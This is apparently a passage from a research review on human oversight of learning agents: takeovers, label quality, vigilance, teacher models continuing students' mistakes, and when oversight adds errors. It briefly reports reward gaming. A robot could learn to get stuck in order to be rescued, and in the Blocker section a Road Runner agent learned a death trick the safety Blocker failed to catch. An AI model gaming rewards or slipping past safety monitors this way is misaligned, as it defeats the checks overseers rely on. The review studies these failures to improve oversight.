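With a single critic, the bonuses would add up and spread to earlier steps. A takeover of 30 steps would add about 0.65 to the value of the state just before it, almost two thirds of the reward for success. The robot could then learn to get stuck so that somebody would rescue it. With two critics, each corrected action gains only 0.025, and the steps that led to the takeover gain nothing. As takeovers become rarer, bonus steps make up a smaller share of the data, and the robot can settle on a better solution than the person's.

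Four people tested six training methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs, and this method had the highest success rates. On a real robot arm with three tasks and one overseer, its success rate was 10 to 50 percent higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30 percent less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained two-armed robot. The comparison method in the table is the same but lacks the bonus.

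| | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket: success | 0% | 50% |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket: steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring beans from a test tube: success | 30% | 70% |
| Pouring beans from a test tube: steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The pouring results come from only ten test attempts per method. In the bottle task, takeovers fell from 36 to 17, while the share of steps under human control fell less.

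The method's value depends on how good the overseer is. When the researchers replaced people with simulated overseers that always succeeded, plain imitation did about as well as the method. The method's advantage was largest with overseers that succeeded only about half the time. It also needs a success signal, which DAgger does not. In the real-robot experiments, the overseer had to reset the scene by hand after each attempt, which the count of human actions leaves out.

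### Late takeovers

An overseer who takes the controls just before a robot hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees, but not to stay on the path. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested the effect of such delays using a simulated walking figure and a simulated expert. They trained the figure with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, which differed in how much error the expert allowed to build up before taking over. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, and runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. Late labels were therefore less useful than prompt ones, but the experiment doesn't show how many more of them would be needed to get the same result.

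The researchers also had people supervise an agent in a simple driving simulator, and they were sometimes late to take over even though no one had told them to wait. Sometimes they failed to react in time, and sometimes they saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

Their remedy takes a little more work from the person, who grades the delay after a takeover, or once all the data is in, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that nobody could still prevent. A model then compares stretches of driving that led to takeovers with stretches that didn't, and infers which earlier actions to avoid. On a simulated highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34 percent of test drives, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger. This took more than 2,200 graded takeovers. When the researchers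 used rough grades instead of the person's own, the rate was 58 percent. At an intersection, the improvement was only from 45 to 40 percent.

Research on partly automated cars shows roughly how long people take to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take back control when the car asks them to. The response time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another collection, of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were busy with something else, especially a mentally demanding task. Some drivers need far longer than the average, so a system designed around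 the average will give them too little time.

At five commands a second, 2.72 seconds is about 14 steps, long enough for the drift to double if it grows by 5 percent per step. These times are counted from an alarm, but the overseer of a learning agent usually has to notice the problem first.

An alarm doesn't always leave enough time to respond either. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars issued takeover requests an average of only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. Earlier requests help, but Liang and colleagues conclude that results get worse again if the warning comes much too early. Drivers may then take it for a false alarm.

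### Labels from people who are not in control

People may give worse labels when they aren't in control, which would weaken the advantage that labels have over takeovers in the theory of noisy experts.

When DAgger mixes the expert's actions with the learner's, the car responds to the driver's steering only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like a lag, and that people change how they steer in response. Pilots who sense that they have lost some control of an aircraft tend to overcorrect, and repeated overcorrections can make it swing back and forth.

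When Kelly and colleagues tested DAgger, the driver's share of control began at 85 percent and fell to 44 percent by the fifth round. The policy became unstable in the later rounds, and they suspect the labels had worsened. In tests on a real car, the policy trained with takeovers had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the behavior cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had little data from the car. The methods also collected labels in different states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

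*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) examined label quality more directly. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller and then 40 more. Each also labeled 40 of the robot's own attempts by watching them at half speed and marking with a mouse what the robot should have done. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for those trained partly on labels.

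Five of the students then drove the arm again and tried to reproduce their own commands in the labeling program. Their labels had a correlation with their commands of 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, which means that the labels for extending it shared only about 5 percent of their variation with the commands. Some of the mismatch may come from the change of device. Bad labels were probably not the only cause of the lower success rate, because the robot's attempts also led to awkward positions that called for more complicated corrections.

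Repetition can overcome truly random errors. In a simulated maze with five possible actions, Laskey and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the labels with random ones, which made about 24 percent of all labels wrong. Both training methods still eventually matched the expert, but they needed more data.

The number of labels needed depends heavily on how often the person is right. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two actions, and each choice has the same independent chance of being right. If that chance is 69.9 percent, the top of the range in the *Q-OIL* study, about 15 choices give a 95 percent probability that the majority is right. At 51.8 percent, the bottom of the range, it takes about 2,100. These numbers are only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a neural network can combine answers from similar states. Still, a label count means little unless we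 know how reliable the labels are.

### Conflicting habits

People make consistent errors as well as random ones. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021), 34 people watched 12 recorded drives in a simulator and showed what the car should have done by turning a steering wheel that had no effect on it. Compared with a planning program's steering, some people turned too far and others not far enough, and some turned early and others late. These habits were so regular that a model of each person's style improved the corrections by 63 percent on a drive it had not been trained on.

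So correcting for a fixed habit may take only one calibration session instead of many repeated labels. But the calibration requires tasks for which a program already has the right answer, and Schrum and colleagues assume that each task has only one. Without calibration, labels from people with different habits contradict each other.

Corrections can contradict each other even when each one is good. Suppose one overseer always moves the gripper 4 centimeters to the left of an object to grasp it, and another moves it 4 centimeters to the right. A policy trained to minimize the squared error learns the average and drives the gripper into the object. More corrections from each overseer would not change this. The overseers could agree on one side, or the engineers could use a diffusion policy, which can learn both grasps.

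The same person isn't consistent about when to step in. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot attempts, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one, 13 percent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. These two could remember how each video ended, so operators who see a run only once may vary even more.

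Inconsistent timing is a problem for methods that treat the moments before a takeover as mistakes. If a person takes over 100 frames later on one occasion than on another, the same behavior counts as acceptable before the later takeover and as a mistake before the earlier one. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore learns the whole range of outcomes that may follow an action, instead of only the average, and chooses actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. In a simulated task of arranging boxes, it succeeded 94 percent of the time, well ahead of the other methods. People chose when to intervene in these simulations, but trained programs supplied the corrections, so the result is little evidence of how the method handles badly chosen corrective actions.

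### Attention and trust

All these studies assume that the overseer is still paying attention. Since Mackworth's experiments in 1948, psychologists have known that people who watch for rare, brief signals miss more of them as time passes. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though nobody has fully explained it.

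Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in their review, *The vigilance decrement*, that Mackworth found a robust decline in observers' performance after the first half hour of a watch. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Later researchers found that people also respond more slowly as a watch goes on. In one experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both problems. Psychologists still disagree about whether tired observers see less clearly, become more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking.

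Breaks add to the time that supervision takes. One overseer who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour breaks would need about 44 hours to cover the 22 hours of runs in the more favorable Stagger example. Two people taking turns would each spend about 22 hours watching and resting. The laboratory results may not apply exactly to supervising robots, because a robot's drift can stay visible for several seconds and each takeover interrupts the monotony.

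Trust in the automation can also distort a person's judgment. Zhu and colleagues suggest that overseers react later as the agent improves because they expect it to recover by itself. Direct evidence of the harm from such trust is harder to find. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people searched for undersea threats with automatic cues as they grew more tired. They detected about 80 percent of the threats, but they also reported a threat in 72 to 80 percent of the cases where there was none. Before they were tired, the cues had not improved their detection. People may have followed the cues too readily, but the study included no tired sessions without cues, so it is unclear what the cues contributed.

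If an overseer had the same error rates and one situation in ten needed a correction, only about one takeover in ten would be necessary. The other nine would still take up human time, and most of their labels would come from states where the agent didn't need help.

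## Can the expert still give the right answer in situations the agent has created?

Experts often do worse when they have to continue from an agent's mistakes. In one experiment with language models, a teacher solved 61 percent of a set of math problems by itself, but only 29 percent when it had to finish answers that a weaker student had half written.

The bounds on the number of labels use the expert's action as the target in every state the learner reaches. DAgger's loss is how often the learner disagrees with the expert, so a learner that perfectly copies a confused expert has zero loss. The bounds still hold when the expert is confused, but they become useless. If the expert can't cope with the state that follows a wrong action, the recoverability μ can be close to H, and corrections then have no proven advantage over demonstrations.

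When an agent drifts, the expert is more likely to give a wrong answer because the resulting situations are unfamiliar to the expert too. Most drivers have some experience of steering back from the edge of a lane. But a programmer who takes over from an agent after 30 turns inherits a design that an experienced programmer may never have chosen, along with any false assumptions behind it.

### The completion test

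With language models as experts, researchers can measure this effect cheaply.

1. A weaker model, the student, writes a complete answer to a problem.
2. The researchers keep only the beginning, such as the first half.
3. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the problem and this beginning, then writes the rest. It can contradict the student's text but can't delete it.
4. A program checks the final answer. The researchers compare the teacher's score with its score when it writes the whole answer.

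*O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The teacher scored 85.8 percent alone and the student 73.8 percent. When the teacher had to finish an answer the student had started, it did worse the more the student had already written.

Some decline is unavoidable, because once the student's answer is complete, the teacher has nothing left to write and its score must equal the student's. The useful question is how early the teacher loses its lead. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two pairs of models, averaged over five sets of competition problems.

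| Share of the answer written by the student | Qwen3-4B as teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 40.3% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 37.7% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |
| All (the student's own score) | 12.5% | 29.6% |

The Qwen teacher started 48.5 percentage points ahead of its student but had lost more than half of that lead after a quarter of the student's text. The DeepSeek teacher had lost about a third of its lead by the same point.

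On-policy distillation, which trains a student on a teacher's scores for the student's own text, raised the DeepSeek student's average by only 0.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher was barely better than the student in the states where it gave those scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen teacher lost even more of its lead over its student, yet that student's average still rose by 19 points.

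The decline can also be small. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, tested a newer Qwen teacher on eight sets of math problems. The teacher scored 57.8 percent alone and an average of 53.7 percent when it continued a student's answer that had been cut off 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the way through. The student scored 22.5 percent alone, so the teacher kept almost nine tenths of its lead.

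These experiments don't fully explain why the results differ so much. The student paired with Zhang and colleagues' Qwen teacher was a base model that had not gone through the teacher's later training, so the student's text may have been unfamiliar to the teacher in style as well as wrong in content. The researchers also didn't have the teachers continue their own half-finished answers, so some of the decline may come from continuing any long, unfinished text, whoever wrote it.

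Zu and colleagues also found that their student did better the more of the answer the teacher had written. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports the same for untrained students on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The researchers always removed at least the last 512 tokens of the teacher's text, so that it was unlikely to contain the final answer.

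### How an expert comes to adopt the agent's mistake

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, ran the completion test separately on student attempts that had ended in a right answer and those that had ended in a wrong one. As the student's text grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly on the failed attempts but stayed about the same or rose on the successful ones.

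The teacher in this experiment was the same model as the student, but with a reference solution in its prompt, and it still failed to correct the student's work.

*Knowing When to Teach* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this happens. A student working in Korean kept writing that a regular dodecagon has ten sides. The teacher, which had the solution, predicted the next token at each of these points. The first two times, it gave more probability to the digit that would make the number twelve. The third time, about 300 tokens into the answer, it gave more probability to the student's wrong digit.

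Cho and colleagues then tested the teacher on problems that it could solve alone but the student had got wrong. The teacher still recovered less often as the student's text grew longer, so the problems' difficulty wasn't the cause. The teacher also began to go along with the student's text earlier in languages with less training data, such as Bengali, Telugu and Swahili.

The problem also occurs outside math. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which the teacher saw a close-up of the relevant part of an image. As its prompt included more of the student's mistaken reasoning, the teacher went from preferring the right answer to preferring the student's wrong one.

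Song and Zheng report that a teacher's confidence didn't consistently predict how reliable it was on code and math, so confidence is an unreliable warning of mistakes. This matters for the labeling methods described earlier, because a confident wrong label looks the same as a confident right one.

### Using only part of a run

One response is to stop using the teacher's advice after a certain point. Zu and colleagues use it only for the first 20 percent of each answer. This worked better than using it throughout, and using only the last 20 percent worked worse. Training on the first 20 percent also brought the student closer to the teacher later in the answer.

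The complete method raised the student's average over seven benchmarks from 24.9 to 26.8 percent with one teacher and from 45.3 to 50.6 percent with a stronger one. But the method also changes how training compares the student's and teacher's probabilities, and that change contributed more to the gain than the cut.

Wang and colleagues shorten only the failed attempts. To choose the cutoff, they calculate the teacher's average uncertainty up to each token, separately for successful and failed attempts. The two averages are nearly equal at first, then become higher for the failed attempts. The cutoff is the last point where they cross, which was about 100 tokens into the answer for a model with 4 billion parameters. Shortening every attempt at that point gave worse results than shortening only the failed ones, because it removed useful guidance on the successful ones.

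Cho and colleagues add a direct check of whether the teacher can still reach the right answer. They set a cutoff where the teacher begins to assign the student's text almost as high a probability as the student does, which was on average 7 to 10 percent of the way through. The teacher then completes the answer from there, and training uses its feedback on the text before the cutoff only if the completed answer is correct. For the smallest model, average accuracy across ten languages was 9.95 percent with feedback on whole answers, 10.76 percent with the cutoff alone and 11.60 percent with both the cutoff and the check. The benefit was most consistent in languages where the model was weak. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the method did slightly worse than ordinary distillation in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese taken together.

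Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, keep or discard whole attempts. For each one, they average

log(teacher's probability/student's probability)

over all the tokens the student wrote. If the average is positive, training makes the attempt more likely overall, and if it is negative, less likely. They discard wrong answers with a positive average and right answers with a negative one. This raised the average over seven math benchmarks from 40.7 to 45.9 percent for a student with 4 billion parameters and from 44.3 to 49.4 percent for one with 8 billion.

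All these methods except Zu and colleagues' need a way to check the final answer. They also discard labels, which matters little when a computer produces them but a lot when a person does. With a human expert, it would be better to choose in advance which states to show them.

On long tasks, early labels also miss mistakes that only become possible late in a run. Lauffer and colleagues' student agents learned slightly more from later takeovers, but the researchers had already discarded the runs in which the expert couldn't recover. Checking whether the expert can still finish the task may therefore be better than setting a fixed limit on how late in a run to ask the expert.

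### Staying close to the expert's own runs

Another approach is to avoid the student's worst states altogether. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use tools over several steps.

1. Record the teacher's own runs, including the results its tools returned.
2. Pick a step in one of them, choosing early steps more often. In the main experiments, each step is 0.6 times as likely as the one before it.
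3. Show the student everything up to that step and let it write the next action.
4. Have the teacher score the student's action token by token, and train the student on these scores. Nobody carries the action out.

Only the last action comes from the student, so the training states are close to those in ordinary demonstrations. This reintroduces some of the covariate shift that DAgger was designed to remove. Liao and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on the difference between the loss that training measures and the loss that matters. At each step, the difference is at most

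2B·TV + ε.

TV is the distance between the distribution of training states and the distribution of states the student reaches by itself. It ranges from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. B is the largest possible loss in one state. ε measures how much the loss changes when the teacher's answers replace ideal ones in the training states. Training on the student's own runs makes TV zero but can make ε large. Training on the teacher's runs keeps ε small but makes TV larger. Which choice is better depends on how quickly the teacher becomes unreliable, which the bound doesn't specify.

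The table gives the average accuracy of a student with 4 billion parameters.

| Task and teacher | Trained on the student's own runs | Trained on replayed teacher runs |
|---|---|---|
| Math, 4-billion-parameter teacher | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Math, 8-billion-parameter teacher | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Math, 30-billion-parameter teacher | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Search, 4-billion-parameter teacher | 40.6% | 40.5% |
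| Search, 8-billion-parameter teacher | 39.1% | 39.0% |

The largest gain on a single benchmark was on AIME 2024, where the student's score rose from 28.3 to 36.7 percent with the 8-billion-parameter teacher. That gain is about two and a half problems out of 30, averaged over eight attempts at each problem.

Replay didn't improve accuracy on the search tasks, where the agent looks up facts to answer questions. Liao and colleagues explain that the teacher stays reliable on the student's own searches, so there is little to fix. The runs were also shorter, with at most four tool calls compared with 16 in math, so the student had less opportunity to drift. Replay still needed no tool calls during training and was at least four times as fast per run.

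The claim that replay helps most when the teacher is much stronger than the student is less convincing. The strongest teacher, with 30 billion parameters, produced a smaller gain for this student than either of the other two teachers.

Other results favor training from states the student itself has reached. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a strong teacher, GLM-5.2, continued command-line work that different models had begun, and a student with 9 billion parameters learned from the continuations. The student solved 33.3 percent of the tasks after training on continuations of its own beginnings, and 29.2 percent after training on continuations of the teacher's. Beginnings from two larger models in the student's family gave results in between.

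The two studies don't contradict each other, because they use different tasks and different forms of teacher advice. If the teacher can still do good work from the student's states, those states are the most useful ones for training. Replay makes sense when the teacher can't do good work from them, or when running the student is expensive.

### Training the expert on the agent's work

Training can also make the teacher better at recovering. Ma and colleagues first collect unfinished answers from the student. The teacher practices completing them and earns a reward whenever the final answer is right, but it never learns to imitate the student's text. They then use the trained teacher for distillation as usual.

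They compared it with the original teacher and with a teacher given ordinary extra training, which solved problems from the start. The last two columns give the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter student after distillation. In the final column, the teacher also took over the writing for short stretches during training.

| Teacher | Working alone | Continuing student text | Student, scores only | Student, scores and takeovers |
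|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Extra training from the start | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Training on student text | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Ordinary training raised the teacher's score when working alone by 3.8 points but its score on student text by only 0.5 points, and its students hardly benefited. The teacher trained on student text was slightly worse at working alone but taught better. It also helped an even smaller student whose text it had never seen.

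Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same method and found a larger effect. After training, their Qwen teacher solved 49.9 percent of the problems when the student had written half the answer, up from 28.9 percent. Its score working alone fell from 61.0 to 54.4 percent. The students' averages rose by 3.8, 3.0 and 0.8 points in three pairings, though the researchers warn against reading much into the last figure.

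This remedy helps most when the completion test shows a steep decline. It requires many problems whose answers a program can check, and both studies covered only math. As the student improves, it makes different mistakes, so the teacher may need further practice. Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole process once and gained another 1.3 points, but they can't separate the effect of the new practice material from that of longer training.

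Human experts could practice on an agent's unfinished work in the same way. The results with models suggest that being good at a task can be quite different from being good at rescuing someone else's attempt, but they don't show how much practice people would need or how much it would help.

### What the tests on models imply for people

No people took part in these experiments, so they provide only an analogy for human overseers. People have some advantages over the teachers. A programmer can delete the agent's work and start again, run the code, or ask a colleague, while the teachers had to continue from whatever the student had written. But a person may skim 30 turns of an agent's work, which a model reads in seconds, and miss the false assumption in turn 4.

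The analogy is even weaker when the agent is more capable than its overseer, because nearly all the teachers described above were better at the task than their students. A less capable overseer can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The overseer may not see the error. A program can look well organized and still be wrong in a case that nobody tested. Gan and colleagues found a similar failure in a teacher model, which sometimes preferred a wrong answer because parts of it resembled text to which the teacher assigned high probability. Asking for more labels doesn't help, since the overseer would approve the same action again.

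**The overseer may see the error but not know the right action.** Someone can notice that a program gives the wrong total without knowing how to repair it. The overseer can then only reject the agent's action, which teaches the agent little.

**The overseer may reject a good action because it looks unfamiliar**, so a correct decision gets the wrong label. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, the teacher marked down some right answers, which the researchers attribute to the student reaching them in a way that was unusual for the teacher. In a related experiment, Liao and colleagues replaced the teacher's recorded runs with runs by larger or stronger models, and the students did worse. Their explanation is that the teacher's advice is reliable only in states it would likely reach itself.

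The *Q-OIL* study hints at the same problem in people, because the robot learned actions that differed from its overseers' but seemed at least as good. But the study didn't test whether people would have rejected those actions.

#### When oversight adds errors

A simple calculation shows how the three failures combine. Let e be the agent's error rate and c the share of its errors that the overseer notices. Let f be the share of good actions that the overseer wrongly rejects, and r the chance that the overseer's replacement for a rejected action is right. The overseer then reduces the number of wrong actions only if

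e·c·r > (1 − e)·f·(1 − r).

The left side is the rate at which the overseer fixes errors, and the right side is the rate at which the overseer replaces good actions with bad ones. An overseer who misses errors has a low c, one who doesn't know the right action has a low r, and one who distrusts unfamiliar actions has a high f.

Suppose an overseer notices 80 percent of errors, wrongly rejects 5 percent of good actions, and supplies a correct replacement 90 percent of the time. The table shows the results for 10,000 actions.

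| Agent's error rate | Errors without overseer | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors with overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 720 | 45 | 325 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 72 | 50 | 78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 50 | 53 |

The same overseer removes two thirds of a poor agent's errors but makes a very good agent five times worse. With these numbers, the overseer stops helping once the agent makes fewer than about one error in 145 actions.

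When an agent is rarely wrong, rejecting fewer of its good actions helps more than catching more of its errors. If the overseer caught every error of the best agent, the total would fall only from 53 to 51. If it wrongly rejected 0.5 percent of good actions instead of 5 percent, the total would fall to about 8, slightly better than with no overseer.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If the agent's rare errors are catastrophic and the overseer's are minor, oversight can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors. The calculation also assumes that the overseer's replacement actions are equally reliable in every situation. A very capable agent's remaining errors are probably on the hardest decisions, where a less capable overseer is least likely to know the right action.

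#### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Some methods let a model learn from a supervisor that is worse at the task. In one that Song and Zheng describe, On-Policy Critique Distillation, a weak critic comments on the student's work. A frozen copy of the student reads the accepted comments, and the student is trained to match that copy's predictions. The critic only has to point out what is wrong, while the more capable model works out what to do instead. This helps when r is low but not when c is low, because the critic still has to notice the error.

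Another method they describe, W2S-OPD, uses two models that can both be weaker than the student. One is better than the other, and the difference between them indicates the direction of improvement. For each possible next token, the training target starts from the student's original score (the number that the model converts into a probability) and adds a multiple of

better model's score − worse model's score.

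Suppose the student originally gave the right token a probability of 40 percent and the only alternative 60 percent. The better small model gives the right token 60 percent, and the worse one gives it 30 percent. Adding the full difference produces a target of 70 percent, which is higher than any of the three models gave. But if the small models share a mistake, the difference between them contains no information about it.

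An overseer could write comments like the weak critic's, such as "this total doesn't match the invoice", and leave the repair to the agent. This takes less work than writing the repair, and an unfounded objection does less harm if the agent can check it before changing anything. But the agent decides how to interpret the comment, so someone still has to confirm that the error is gone.

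## Does a more capable agent need less human time?

A more capable agent makes fewer errors, so people spend less time fixing them. Records from one company's coding agent show that people stepped in less often per session as the agent improved. But training away the remaining errors takes more human time, because someone has to look through more good actions to find each bad one. Capable agents also produce more work, and at one software company human reviewers couldn't keep up with it.

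### Fixing errors and collecting them

If an agent becomes ten times as reliable, people spend a tenth as much time fixing its errors over the same number of actions. But suppose its developers need 120 examples of one kind of error to train the agent to avoid it. If a person has to watch the agent to find them, collecting the examples takes ten times as long as before.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for this collecting time, worked out after an experiment with three Atari games. The agents learned by reinforcement, while a second program learned to imitate a human overseer's vetoes.

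1. The game runs slowly for about four and a half hours while a person watches every frame.
2. When the agent is about to do something the person considers catastrophic, the person blocks it. A safe action takes its place, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these records which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold so that it lets very few catastrophes through, at the price of blocking some safe actions.
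4. The Blocker takes over from the person for good, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent any of these by changing the agent's action at the last moment, and so didn't have to be good at the games.

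Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

An agent playing Road Runner can score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position presumably looked too different from the training data for the Blocker to recognize the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate to a twentieth of its previous level. Few uses of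 human time in this field have helped this much, though this is only one case.

Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped completely. Tests in Pong suggested that forgetting was the reason. Once an agent avoids a mistake, it no longer sees examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. Even after mastering Pong, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about one game in 80. When the researchers switched off both learning and randomness, it attempted none.

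#### The formula

The Blocker needs a certain number of labeled catastrophes, and the person has to watch everything that happens between them. So

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

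After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this good, they would have needed 9.6 million seconds to collect the same 120 examples for teaching a program one very simple rule. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 67 working weeks of 40 hours.

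The table compares this with the time needed to fix the errors in a million actions, assuming that each fix takes one minute.

| Error rate | Fixing all errors in a million actions | Watching until 120 errors have occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 166 | 100 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 hours | 267 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 minutes | 2,667 hours |

The figures in the middle column apply only if people already know where the errors are. Watching all million actions to find them takes 222 hours at 0.8 seconds each, whatever the error rate. A more reliable agent therefore saves human time only if people learn of its errors some other way, such as through a failed test, a customer's complaint or the agent's request for help.

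Pong needed few examples because its catastrophe was simple. Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, in which an agent can die by walking off a ledge. An agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that watching it would take at least a year, and at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take two and a half years.

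Many tasks also take longer to judge than a frame of Pong. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a change to a program, and one change in 1,000 contains a particular security flaw. Finding 120 examples by reading every change would take 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work.

### Looking for errors where they are likely

If a program picks out the suspicious observations and a person reviews only those, the human time in the formula shrinks in proportion to the share that the person sees. It grows again if the program misses some errors, because the agent then has to run longer to produce 120 errors that the person can label.

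For the agent that errs once in 100,000 observations, the time falls from 2,667 hours to 27 if the program shows the person 1 percent of observations and these include every error. If they include only 80 percent of the errors, the time is 33 hours. But the missing 20 percent may all be of the same kind, and then the Blocker never gets an example of it. Saunders and colleagues therefore require that a program that decides when to call the overseer miss no new type of catastrophe. None of the query triggers described earlier meets that standard.

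The other option is to deliberately make the errors more frequent. If an agent that seeks out catastrophes attempts one every 166 observations, collecting 120 examples takes 4.4 hours again. This is safe only in a simulator or with a person ready to block every attempt. Saunders and colleagues trained a Pong agent to seek catastrophes by rewarding it for entering the forbidden zone, but they used it to test the finished Blocker, which stopped every attempt. They suggest collecting examples with agents that explore aggressively from the start.

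Under the formula, it is also better to collect examples early, while the agent still errs often. Saunders and colleagues note that an agent that learns faster can take up more of the overseer's time, because its catastrophes become rare before there are enough of them to train the Blocker. But early examples can miss errors that appear later, as when the Road Runner agent found its trick at the top of the screen only after millions of frames.

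Deliberate searches for failures also help with testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary tests are so inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures that they can create a false sense of safety. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 observations, a tester needs about 300,000 independent observations with no failures. At 0.8 seconds each, this takes 67 hours and produces no examples of failure to train on. Searching for situations where the agent fails can produce examples much sooner, but it doesn't show how often those situations occur in normal use.

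Later researchers have made better use of the overseer's labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained four Blockers instead of one, along with a model that predicts the effects of actions. Before each action, their program simulates the next few steps. If the Blockers predict a catastrophe in any of them, a planning program chooses a different action. This can prevent catastrophes that would be unavoidable by the last step, such as when a moving object can't turn in time.

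On five simulated control tasks, Xu and colleagues' method caused fewer catastrophes than the methods they compared it with, including a version of the original one. But their method and that version used the same Blockers, so the comparison doesn't show that the overseer could have supplied fewer labels. Their method also encourages the agent to explore only where the Blockers predict little danger, which makes training safer but is the opposite of seeking out failures. The AIM method described earlier does reduce how much the expert has to watch, by predicting when the expert would step in, though its expert was a program.

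### What the records of coding agents show

The best public data on the time people spend fixing errors as they arise comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, the company's agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

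*SWE-Together* (2026) tests the link between an agent's ability and the corrections it needs under more controlled conditions, by turning real coding sessions into repeatable tasks in which a simulated user guides the agent. Agents that solved more of the tasks needed far fewer corrections. The test leaves out some of what real users do, since the simulated user can't interrupt an agent mid-task or edit files, and the tasks have clear goals.

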